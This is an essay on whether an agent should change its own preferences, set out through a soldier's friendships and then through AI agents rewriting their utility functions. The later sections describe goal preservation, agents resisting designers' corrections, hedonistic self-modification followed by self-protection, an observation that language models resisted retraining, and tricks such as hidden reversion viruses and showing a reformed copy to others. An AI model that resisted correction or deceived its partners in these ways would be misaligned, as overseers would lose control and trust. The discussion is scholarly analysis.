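In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person making a decision as if he were choosing for a group made up of his past, present and future selves. Each self scores every outcome. For each outcome, the person takes a weighted average of the scores, with weights that sum to 1, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability as usual.

The chooser uses only his present estimates for the probabilities. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want to get the facts right, so none can complain if the chooser relies on his best current judgement. They could complain if he relied only on his current values, because they do not share those values.

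Take the recruit at the dangerous front, where the risk is 3 per cent. Leave out his childhood, and count a year of ordinary life as 1. The recruit gives 51 to a long life with friends and 1 to an early death on a grenade, as before. Suppose the devoted soldier would give 55 to the long life, because he values the friendships more now that he has them, and 10 to dying for his friends. Then:

Friendship, by the recruit's scores = 0.97 × 51 + 0.03 × 1 = 49.5

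Friendship, by the soldier's scores = 0.97 × 55 + 0.03 × 10 = 53.65

If he keeps his distance, he never becomes the devoted soldier, so his present and later selves both score that life at 50. With equal weights, friendship scores (49.5 + 53.65) ÷ 2, or about 51.6, so he should make friends. The same holds as long as his later self gets more than about 12 per cent of the weight. At the original risk of 1 in 1,000, the two scores for friendship are 50.95 and about 54.96. Both are above 50, so he should make friends whatever the weights.

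The sum also answers part of MacIntosh's case against prudence. Nobody can act on two opposed rankings at once, as he says, but an average of the two is a single ranking that someone can act on without contradiction. MacIntosh can still ask why a recruit who does not care about the average should follow it. Pettigrew's appeal to complaints will persuade only a recruit who thinks his future self has a claim on him.

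The sum also assumes that the recruit's scores and the soldier's are on the same scale, and some philosophers doubt that this makes sense even for two selves of one person. Pettigrew concedes that his rule's advice can depend on how finely the outcomes are described, though he thinks he can deal with this.

A more practical objection is that the rule does not determine the weights. Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) illustrates this with Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity but will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to one's present self, with similar values and shared memories, so Fernando should bind himself. Burri replies with Fernanda, who wants the portraits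 now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning she should commit the money to portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

Closeness probably gives the devoted soldier's preferences a good deal of weight, since he remembers being the recruit and still shares most of the recruit's tastes. Many people would also think the soldier's values better than the recruit's. But if the recruit gives those values extra weight for that reason, he is relying on morality, and Kavka's project was to show how far self-interest could go without it.

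Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, uses no weights. He suggests that people judge in advance whether a possible future self's point of view would be better than their own, worse, or not comparable. They should seek the better ones, avoid the worse ones and not worry about the rest. Education leads to a better point of view and brainwashing to a worse one, while a change of taste may lead to one that is merely different. If the soldier learns over the year that Tom is worth caring about, as Millgram's account of experience suggests he might, his change is a kind of education. A recruit who does not yet see why Tom is worth caring about may have trouble telling in advance whether he will learn this or just get used to Tom's company.

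### What a recruit can know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this difficulty central to the subject in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values, as Pettigrew explains in a paper on nudges. Some experiences are also epistemically transformative, meaning they teach people something they could not have learned otherwise. Paul objects that before such an experience we cannot adequately predict how our values would change. A recruit who has never had a close friend may have no idea what friendship would be worth to him, in which case the "one year" in his calculation would be a guess.

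On Pettigrew's approach, the recruit can treat his future values as one more thing he is unsure of. If he thinks friendship is equally likely to turn out to be worth two years to him or nothing, it is worth one year on average. He can base these odds on what he sees in older soldiers. Pettigrew, who spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, similarly watched friends who had once put their social lives first come to prefer time with their children.

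He may still feel that he is using statistics about other men to decide how to live, but he does not need an exact figure. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, friendship has to be worth only 18 days of life to him, and even someone who has never had a close friend might be confident that it is.

### A pill that makes any life satisfying

Later approval is poor evidence that a change was good if the change would have produced that approval either way. Bricker imagines a pill that turns a man into the willing slave of a wicked master. His life is miserable even by his own standards, but the pill also makes him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that could have happened instead. Bricker concludes that it isn't enough for someone to prefer the life he got. The life also has to satisfy his preferences well, which the slave's life does not.

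That rule does not exclude a second pill, which makes whoever takes it completely satisfied with his circumstances, whatever they are. Its user really does score his life highly. If we compare how well each possible self likes his own life, as in the Wyoming case, it seems everyone should take the pill, yet most people find the idea repellent.

Pettigrew's weights do not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the present self gives life on the pill 20, the contented self gives it 100, and both give an ordinary life 50. Life on the pill has the higher weighted average if the contented self gets more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. A stronger pill would lower that threshold by raising the contented self's score, unless scores have an upper limit.

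Bricker considers letting all of a person's possible selves judge each life, so that the many who despise the pill would outvote the few who took it. He rejects this because a person's possible selves are "a pretty shabby lot". They include selves who made each of the mistakes the person could have made, and he sees no reason to care what they think.

Doubts about later approval also arise in cases without pills. One of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the danger will have passed. If she does not wait, she will love the child she has and prefer it to any other she might have had. She will then be glad she did not wait, but that hardly seems a good reason to conceive now. Paul and Cass Sunstein raise a similar worry about nudges, which are small changes in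 how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. If a nudge changes someone's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change.

The soldier's approval is more trustworthy than the pill-taker's because his new preferences can be frustrated. He will be desperate if Tom goes missing. At low risk, the recruit's own ranking already supports the change, and the veteran agrees with it. At a risk of 3 per cent, only the veteran approves. If the veteran says that the evenings are much better than he expected, the recruit should listen, because he wants good evenings too and may have underestimated them. If the veteran says only that Tom is worth dying for, he is expressing the preference that the recruit is deciding whether to acquire.

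### Whether the same person gets the benefit

Bricker doubts that, if he took the contentment pill, the ever-contented person who woke up the next day would be him. He writes that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences is "tantamount to death", so taking the pill would be a kind of suicide.

This answer could be a problem for the soldier. If people are their preferences, a recruit who replaces his most important ones does not survive to enjoy the friendships, and he has given up his life to benefit a stranger.

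MacIntosh replies to this objection that people are by nature able to change. Someone who gives up a belief because of new evidence remains the same person, even if the new belief is the opposite of the old one. He thinks the same is true of someone who changes his preferences because his old preferences gave him reason to. In his most extreme example, a leader with the values of Christ can prevent a nuclear attack only by acquiring those of Dr Strangelove. The leader is still the same person if he reasons his way to the change out of love for his people, but he may not be if someone wipes his brain and installs the same values by force.

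It is odd that two men with the same character could differ in this way because of how they came to have it. The test also seems too easy to pass. A man who wanted contentment above everything and took the pill to get it would pass, no matter how little of his old character was left.

But the soldier's change is defensible on either account. He made friends for reasons he had as a recruit, which is what matters to MacIntosh. He also changed over a year, without the sharp break that worries Bricker, and he still has his memories, his sense of humour and his wish for a long life. He now cares about ten more people and has reversed his ranking of two outcomes he hopes never to face.

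Bricker suspects that survival comes in degrees, and even a small loss would matter to the recruit. Suppose, crudely, that we multiply the value of the soldier's life by the degree to which he is still the recruit. If that is 98 per cent, friendship is worth 0.98 × 50.95 = 49.93 years to the recruit, slightly less than the 50 he could have had alone. Friendship adds only 0.95 years, so losing 2 per cent of himself would cancel the gain. However, a recruit who keeps his distance will also change during a long war, perhaps by growing harder or more bitter, so the loss counts against friendship only if friendship would change him more.

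## Artificial agents that can alter their own objectives

The recruit needs a year among his comrades to change what he wants, and he has little control over exactly what he will end up wanting. A computer program might change its preferences in seconds by rewriting the part of itself that ranks outcomes. It would face a more general form of the recruit's question, which is whether an agent has a reason to replace its preferences when it judges the change by the ones it has now.

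AI theorists usually represent an agent's preferences by a utility function and assume the agent does whatever has the highest expected utility. Here, u is the agent's present function and u′ is the one it might adopt.

### When a new objective does better by the old one

Suppose first that the world responds only to what the agent does. A bridge stands or falls because of how the engineer built it, whatever she hoped to gain by building it. In such a world, the agent cannot gain by changing its objective. Let *a* be the course of action it would follow with u, and *a*′ the course it would follow with u′. Write EU for expected utility as measured by u:

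1. The agent with u picks the best course by u, so EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*x*) for every course *x* open to it.
2. *a*′ is one of those courses, so EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a*′).

The proof assumes that the agent is equally competent at pursuing either objective. Someone who lies awake trying to sleep may fall asleep sooner by trying to follow a dull radio play, but only because he is bad at pursuing sleep directly.

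The proof also fails if others respond to the objective itself. Suppose a partner holds 3 units of a resource, which only the agent can turn into 10. The partner can keep the 3 units or hand them over. If he hands them over, the agent can return 5 and keep 5, or keep all 10. An agent with objective u cares only about how much it ends up with.

| The agent | What the partner does | Agent gets | Partner gets |
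|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps u, and the partner can read it | Refuses | 0 | 3 |
| Adopts a preference for returning the share, and the partner can read it | Hands over the 3 units | 5 | 5 |
| Keeps u, and the partner wrongly trusts it | Hands over the 3 units | 10 | 0 |

A transparent agent, whose preferences others can read, cannot get the 10 it would like most. It can only choose between 0 and 5, so it gains 5 by coming to prefer returning the share.

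Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that changing its utility function can itself be part of an agent's best behaviour by its current utility function, u. This answers the objection that the change may seem contradictory, since the agent could apparently keep u and simply behave as the changed agent would. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot you, and destroy everything you value, unless your utility function changes. No outward act would satisfy him, because he can check your utility function with the scanner.

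We can split the gain from changing into two parts. Let W(g, *x*) be the expected utility, still measured by u, of having objective g and following course *x*. Then:

Gain = [W(u′, *a*′) − W(u, *a*′)] + [W(u, *a*′) − W(u, *a*)]

The first bracket holds the agent's acts fixed and measures what it gets from *having* the new objective, which Kavka called an autonomous effect. The second measures the effect of *acting* on the new objective, which the proof shows can never be positive. The agent benefits from the change when the first bracket outweighs the second.

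In the invented example of the soldier, the first bracket is 1 year and the second is −0.05, which is small only because grenades are rare. In the trust game, they are 5 and 0, since an agent with u has nothing to return. The agent will act on its new preference every time a partner trusts it and will still gain. Kavka's contrast between risking a loss and accepting a certain loss matters only where the agent would lose more by acting on the new preference than it gained from being trusted.

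Partners may misjudge which objective an agent has. If *q* is the probability that they trust an agent with u, and *q*′ the probability that they trust one with u′, the agent can expect 10*q* from keeping u and 5*q*′ from changing to u′. It should change only if *q*′ is more than twice *q*. The strangers in the human experiments trusted defectors about four-fifths as often as cooperators. With such partners, an agent would get about 8 by keeping u and cheating for every 5 it got by changing.

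### Why most agents would keep their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument covers only final goals, which the agent has for their own sake, because any sensible agent drops a subgoal that no longer helps. An example in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot that would resist learning to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

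Bostrom thinks that preserving goals may matter more to a software agent than preserving any particular body, because the agent can switch bodies or copy itself exactly. Survival, however, is one of the recruit's main goals.

Both theorists allow for exceptions. Bostrom lists four:

- Others can perceive the agent's goals and treat it accordingly. To make credible commitments, it might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments and let others verify this.
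- Others have preferences about what the agent's goals should be, and it has reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- The agent has a preference about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.
- Part of the utility function takes up a lot of storage and will hardly ever affect a decision, so the agent deletes it.

Omohundro's exceptions, as Miller and colleagues report them, overlap with these. In his version of the first, an agent adds a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and reveals the change to an opponent, who then decides not to attack. The agent follows the deterrer's strategy, but edits its utility function instead of undergoing re-education. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds some agents in desperate positions. A very poor system might accept payment to start valuing a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid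 destruction.

The trust game is an instance of Bostrom's first exception. The third exception is closer to the part of the soldier's benefit that comes from living a fuller life himself. Bostrom's human example is someone who decides to have a child without much liking children, but expects to come to love this one for its own sake. This person may want to become someone who cares about another, or may want experiences and a role in life that bring that concern with them. A lonely recruit is in much the same position.

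But an artificial agent benefits in this way only if u already assigns value to such things. A program whose objective depends only on the number of paperclips does not get bored, and it gains nothing from having more to live for. Unless storage is a problem, its only reason to change its objective is the effect on how others treat it.

### Judging by present or future utility

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not modify its utility function if it evaluates the change by its current one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show that this result depends heavily on that condition. In their model, each action affects the world and sets the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent assigns each step a value between 0 and 1 and discounts later steps by a factor γ < 1 per step.

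They compare three agents. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. A realistic agent scores the whole future by its current utility function and foresees that changing that function would change its behaviour. An ignorant agent also scores by its current function, but predicts that it will keep behaving as it does now, however it modifies itself.

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and values winning. A bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. With invented numbers, let γ be 0.9, so a constant score of *s* per step adds up to *s*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*s*. Suppose the program averages 0.6 while trying to win, and would average 0.1 by its original standard after the change because it would have no reason to choose good moves.

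| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of entering the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so it may change by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent in effect takes the pill that makes any life satisfying. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might afterwards pursue only its own survival, to keep its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. The realistic agent follows MacIntosh's rule of choosing by one's current preferences. For a programmer, the dispute over which preferences to use in judging the recruit's change is therefore a choice between two formulas that produce very different machines.

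Everitt and colleagues' proof that realistic agents keep their goals also assumes that what the agent observes next cannot depend on how it has modified itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. In effect, they assume that the agent affects the world only through its acts. This is false in the trust game, because the partner looks inside the agent before deciding. An agent in that game that judged by its present utility and knew the partner could read its preferences would adopt the preference for returning the share. The theorem therefore doesn't count against the recruit, because his comrades respond to what he cares about.

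Goal preservation has drawbacks for the agent's designers. If they got u wrong and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the agent to learn better values over time, it may modify itself so that it stops learning. Experimenters have seen some language models resist retraining that would change their values, though a trained habit could produce this without any reasoning about future goals.

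### Promises, silence and a chain of changes

Miller and colleagues expect an agent to want a new utility function only if adopting it would better serve the old one. In most cases, this requires that the agent care how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change. A weaker one may find it hard to refuse, because if everybody knows that it could make itself honest and it does not, they will take this as a sign of dishonesty. Miller and colleagues liken this to a magic spell that makes the caster tell the truth. If such a spell existed, people would wonder about anyone who came to a first date without having cast it.

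Honesty can also leave an agent worse off. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure raids the surrounding fields. Suppose these outcomes are worth 0, −10 and −2 to the defender, respectively. If everyone knows the agent may lie, nobody believes what it says about the castle, and it always gets −2. If everyone knows it cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then gets an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5, which is worse than the −2 it would get if it kept its ability to lie.

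A single change to an agent's utility function may be good by its original values and still lead to disaster by those values. Suppose an agent that values only paperclips allies with one that values only thumbtacks. Each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks, because each expects this to produce more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree, because by their shared function the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first agent had good reasons for both changes, but it now works to eliminate the paperclips it originally valued.

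Something similar could happen to the soldier. He might come to love ten men and, for their sake, make himself ruthless towards everyone else, which he would have hated as a recruit. The recruit can do little to prevent this. The paperclip agent could have added a clause to its new utility function forbidding any later change that was worse by its original utility function. However, its ally would also want to know that the new concern for thumbtacks was safe from later changes, and a clause that protects only paperclips wouldn't guarantee that.

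Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition could push this process to an extreme. If many agents are struggling to survive, and each gains resources by giving more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy, any agent that keeps much of its original goal may die out. They stress that this is only a possibility and that agents could avoid it by coordinating.

An agent can also use a new objective to mislead its enemies about how to hurt it. In one example, a paperclip maximizer expects hostile agents to appear later, so it visibly adopts a horror of *green* paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which increases the number of paperclips in the world.

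### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal works similarly but doesn't require the enemy to be foolish. An agent adopts it so that threats will be aimed at something the agent did not originally value. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain it with a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could have given his agent an additional goal beforehand: to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

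Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob 60, the advertisements would do him 200 of harm, and his agent gives in to such threats 70 per cent of the time. If Alice carries out her threat whenever the agent refuses:

Expected loss without the surrogate goal = 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 102

Expected loss with it = 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42

Alice is no worse off, because she has the same chance of getting the market and loses the same $100 if the agent refuses. So she has no reason to object to the new goal, whereas she might well object if Bob's agent committed itself never to give in to anyone. Bob also does not need to know how likely she is to make a threat.

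The scheme works only if burning the money is harmless to Bob and costs Alice no more than the advertisements would. Alice must also believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal, and the agent must care about the two threats equally. If it cared less about the burning, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. If it cared more, it would give in more often, and Bob would lose the market more often. Even with equal concern, Alice has no reason to prefer burning. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could be slightly less willing to give in to the old threats, though this could backfire if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal.

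Bob's agent now resembles the devoted soldier. By Bob's preferences, it is absurd to give up a market to stop Alice from burning her own money, much as dying on a grenade is absurd by the recruit's. If the agent judged the threat by Bob's preferences when it came, it would refuse to give up the market, and Alice would foresee this and buy the advertisements. The goal therefore protects Bob only if the agent is ready to give up the market even though doing so does him no good at the time.

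### Bargains that are safe whatever the odds

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, a concept from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who leave a negotiation to representatives and would normally tell them to do their best. The people could instead agree to limit the representatives' options and have them value outcomes differently. The new instructions are a *safe* improvement if everyone does at least as well as under the old ones, whatever the probabilities of the various outcomes.

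They begin with a dispute over a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. The version below is invented. Each country can send an army or an unarmed party. An army easily defeats an unarmed party, so by default both send armies. Each country's representative then either demands the desert or yields. The first number in each cell is for the country whose choice is on the left.

| | Other demands | Other yields |
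|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −5, −5 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose both countries agree to send unarmed parties. If both parties demand the desert, they get into a scuffle worth −1 to each country. The other outcomes are worth the same as before. Both countries also tell their representatives to treat a scuffle as if it were worth −5. The representatives then weigh the same values as when they had armies, so they should behave the same way. Whenever there would have been a war, there is a scuffle instead, which leaves each country better off by 4, and neither country loses anything if there would never have been a war.

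The false valuation is essential. The table shows what happens when each representative demands at random, just often enough that the other does equally well by demanding or yielding.

| Arrangement | Chance that each demands | Chance of a clash | True expected result for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armies, with war at −5 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 0.83 |
| Unarmed, with a scuffle counted at its true −1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.50 |
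| Unarmed, with a scuffle counted as −5 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 0.94 |

Disarming alone would leave both countries worse off, because representatives with less to fear make more demands. The countries gain only if their representatives dread a scuffle as much as a war.

For this to work, the representatives must play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally assumes this for games that differ only in their labels and contain no option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. Each outcome of the new game must also be at least as good for both countries as the matching outcome of the old one, and at least one possible outcome must be better. Each country must also be able to rely on the other to follow the agreement, since a country that sends an unarmed party to meet an army will lose badly.

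Such improvements are not always available or easy to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under certain assumptions about how the representatives play, finding one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Some comparisons also do depend on a prediction. In an example from *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone decides whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken, a game much like the one over the desert, or each receive $5. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken.

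Agents may also be able to get the benefit without changing anyone's goals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that "renegotiate". They compute what their ordinary strategies would do and, if the result would be wasteful for both, switch to an outcome that both prefer.

The recruit's bargain is not safe in this sense. If a grenade lands, he ends up worse off by his original ranking than if he had kept his distance, so he needs to estimate the odds.

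### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can be made to respond to a harmless threat as they would to a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in one version and to burn its own money in the other. The researchers usually sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to each kind of threat.

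The simplest method was to prompt the model with an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, which means training the model further, in this case on examples of the desired responses. In a three-step method, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model translated it into the ordinary threat, then answered the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. A variant of this method used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

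Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. On a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

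These results show that models can behave roughly as if they had surrogate goals, but they are weaker evidence that a model can acquire the preference itself. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision reads only about rumours or advertisements and never learns that the real threat is harmless, so it can respond as desired without a new preference. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the steps partly because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in. Such a model would be in the same position as the woman who knows she has no reason to drink the toxin.

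Fine-tuning might come closer to producing a preference. The researchers want the agent to dislike the burning of money only when someone uses it as a threat, which is the sort of narrow preference MacIntosh recommended to deterrers. An agent with a general dislike of burning money might waste Bob's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes.

The models also responded oddly to threats in early trials. Some never gave in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust their instructions before they could test anything. They used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which were old by the time the results appeared in April 2026, and newer models may behave differently. The tests also didn't include an opponent who inspected the agent and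 chose which threat to make, so they don't show whether Alice would believe in the surrogate goal.

### What the soldier has that a program lacks

A program that can rewrite its objective could make itself want the toxin by midnight, which the woman with the vial cannot do. It could also wait to change until it meets a partner worth impressing, whereas the soldier is willing to die throughout his posting. But the soldier's slower change has one advantage, which is that his comrades watch it happen over a year and end up with a good deal of evidence about him. A partner who meets a newly edited program has only the edit as evidence.

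Precision causes a similar problem. A program might easily build into its objective the exceptions that Hooker thought most people could not build into their desires. It could come to value returning the share except when more than a million units are at stake. Its partner therefore has to check the new objective for exceptions, while the soldier's comrades can be fairly sure that his love for them has none.

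A program that has really adopted u′ will refuse to change back once it has the partner's 3 units, because it will judge that change by u′, like the devoted soldier who would not press the button that ended his love. The greater danger is a reversal it arranged while it still had u. Miller and colleagues describe a hidden virus that restores the old utility function after a certain time. The changed agent would strongly oppose this and would spend resources looking for the virus, and it could not trust its own memory of having planted nothing. The program could also cheat by showing its partner a reformed copy while an unreformed one kept control of the resources.

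The partner in the trust game gets 5 if the agent shares, 0 if it reverts to *u* and keeps everything, and 3 if he refuses to deal. If *r* is the chance of reversion, he should hand over his units only if 5(1 − *r*) is greater than 3, so he should refuse if he thinks *r* is 40 per cent or more. The agent would then lose the whole benefit of reforming, even if it was sincere. It should therefore be willing to give up anything less than 5 to prove that it will not revert.

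Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove its objective by publishing its code, or by rewriting the code to make the objective easier to find. They also suggest that a community of agents could submit to a program that inspected each agent and reported only its utility function. Such proof would be far better evidence than a blush or a change in the voice. But it depends on the objective being written somewhere in a form that an inspector can recognise. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and publishing them does not by itself show what the model is aiming at.

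Without such an inspection, a program would have to earn trust through its conduct, as the soldier does, but its record would be weaker evidence than his. A soldier who shared his water all winter probably has the same character in spring, but Miller and colleagues point out that an agent that can change its utility function is harder to judge by its past behavior.
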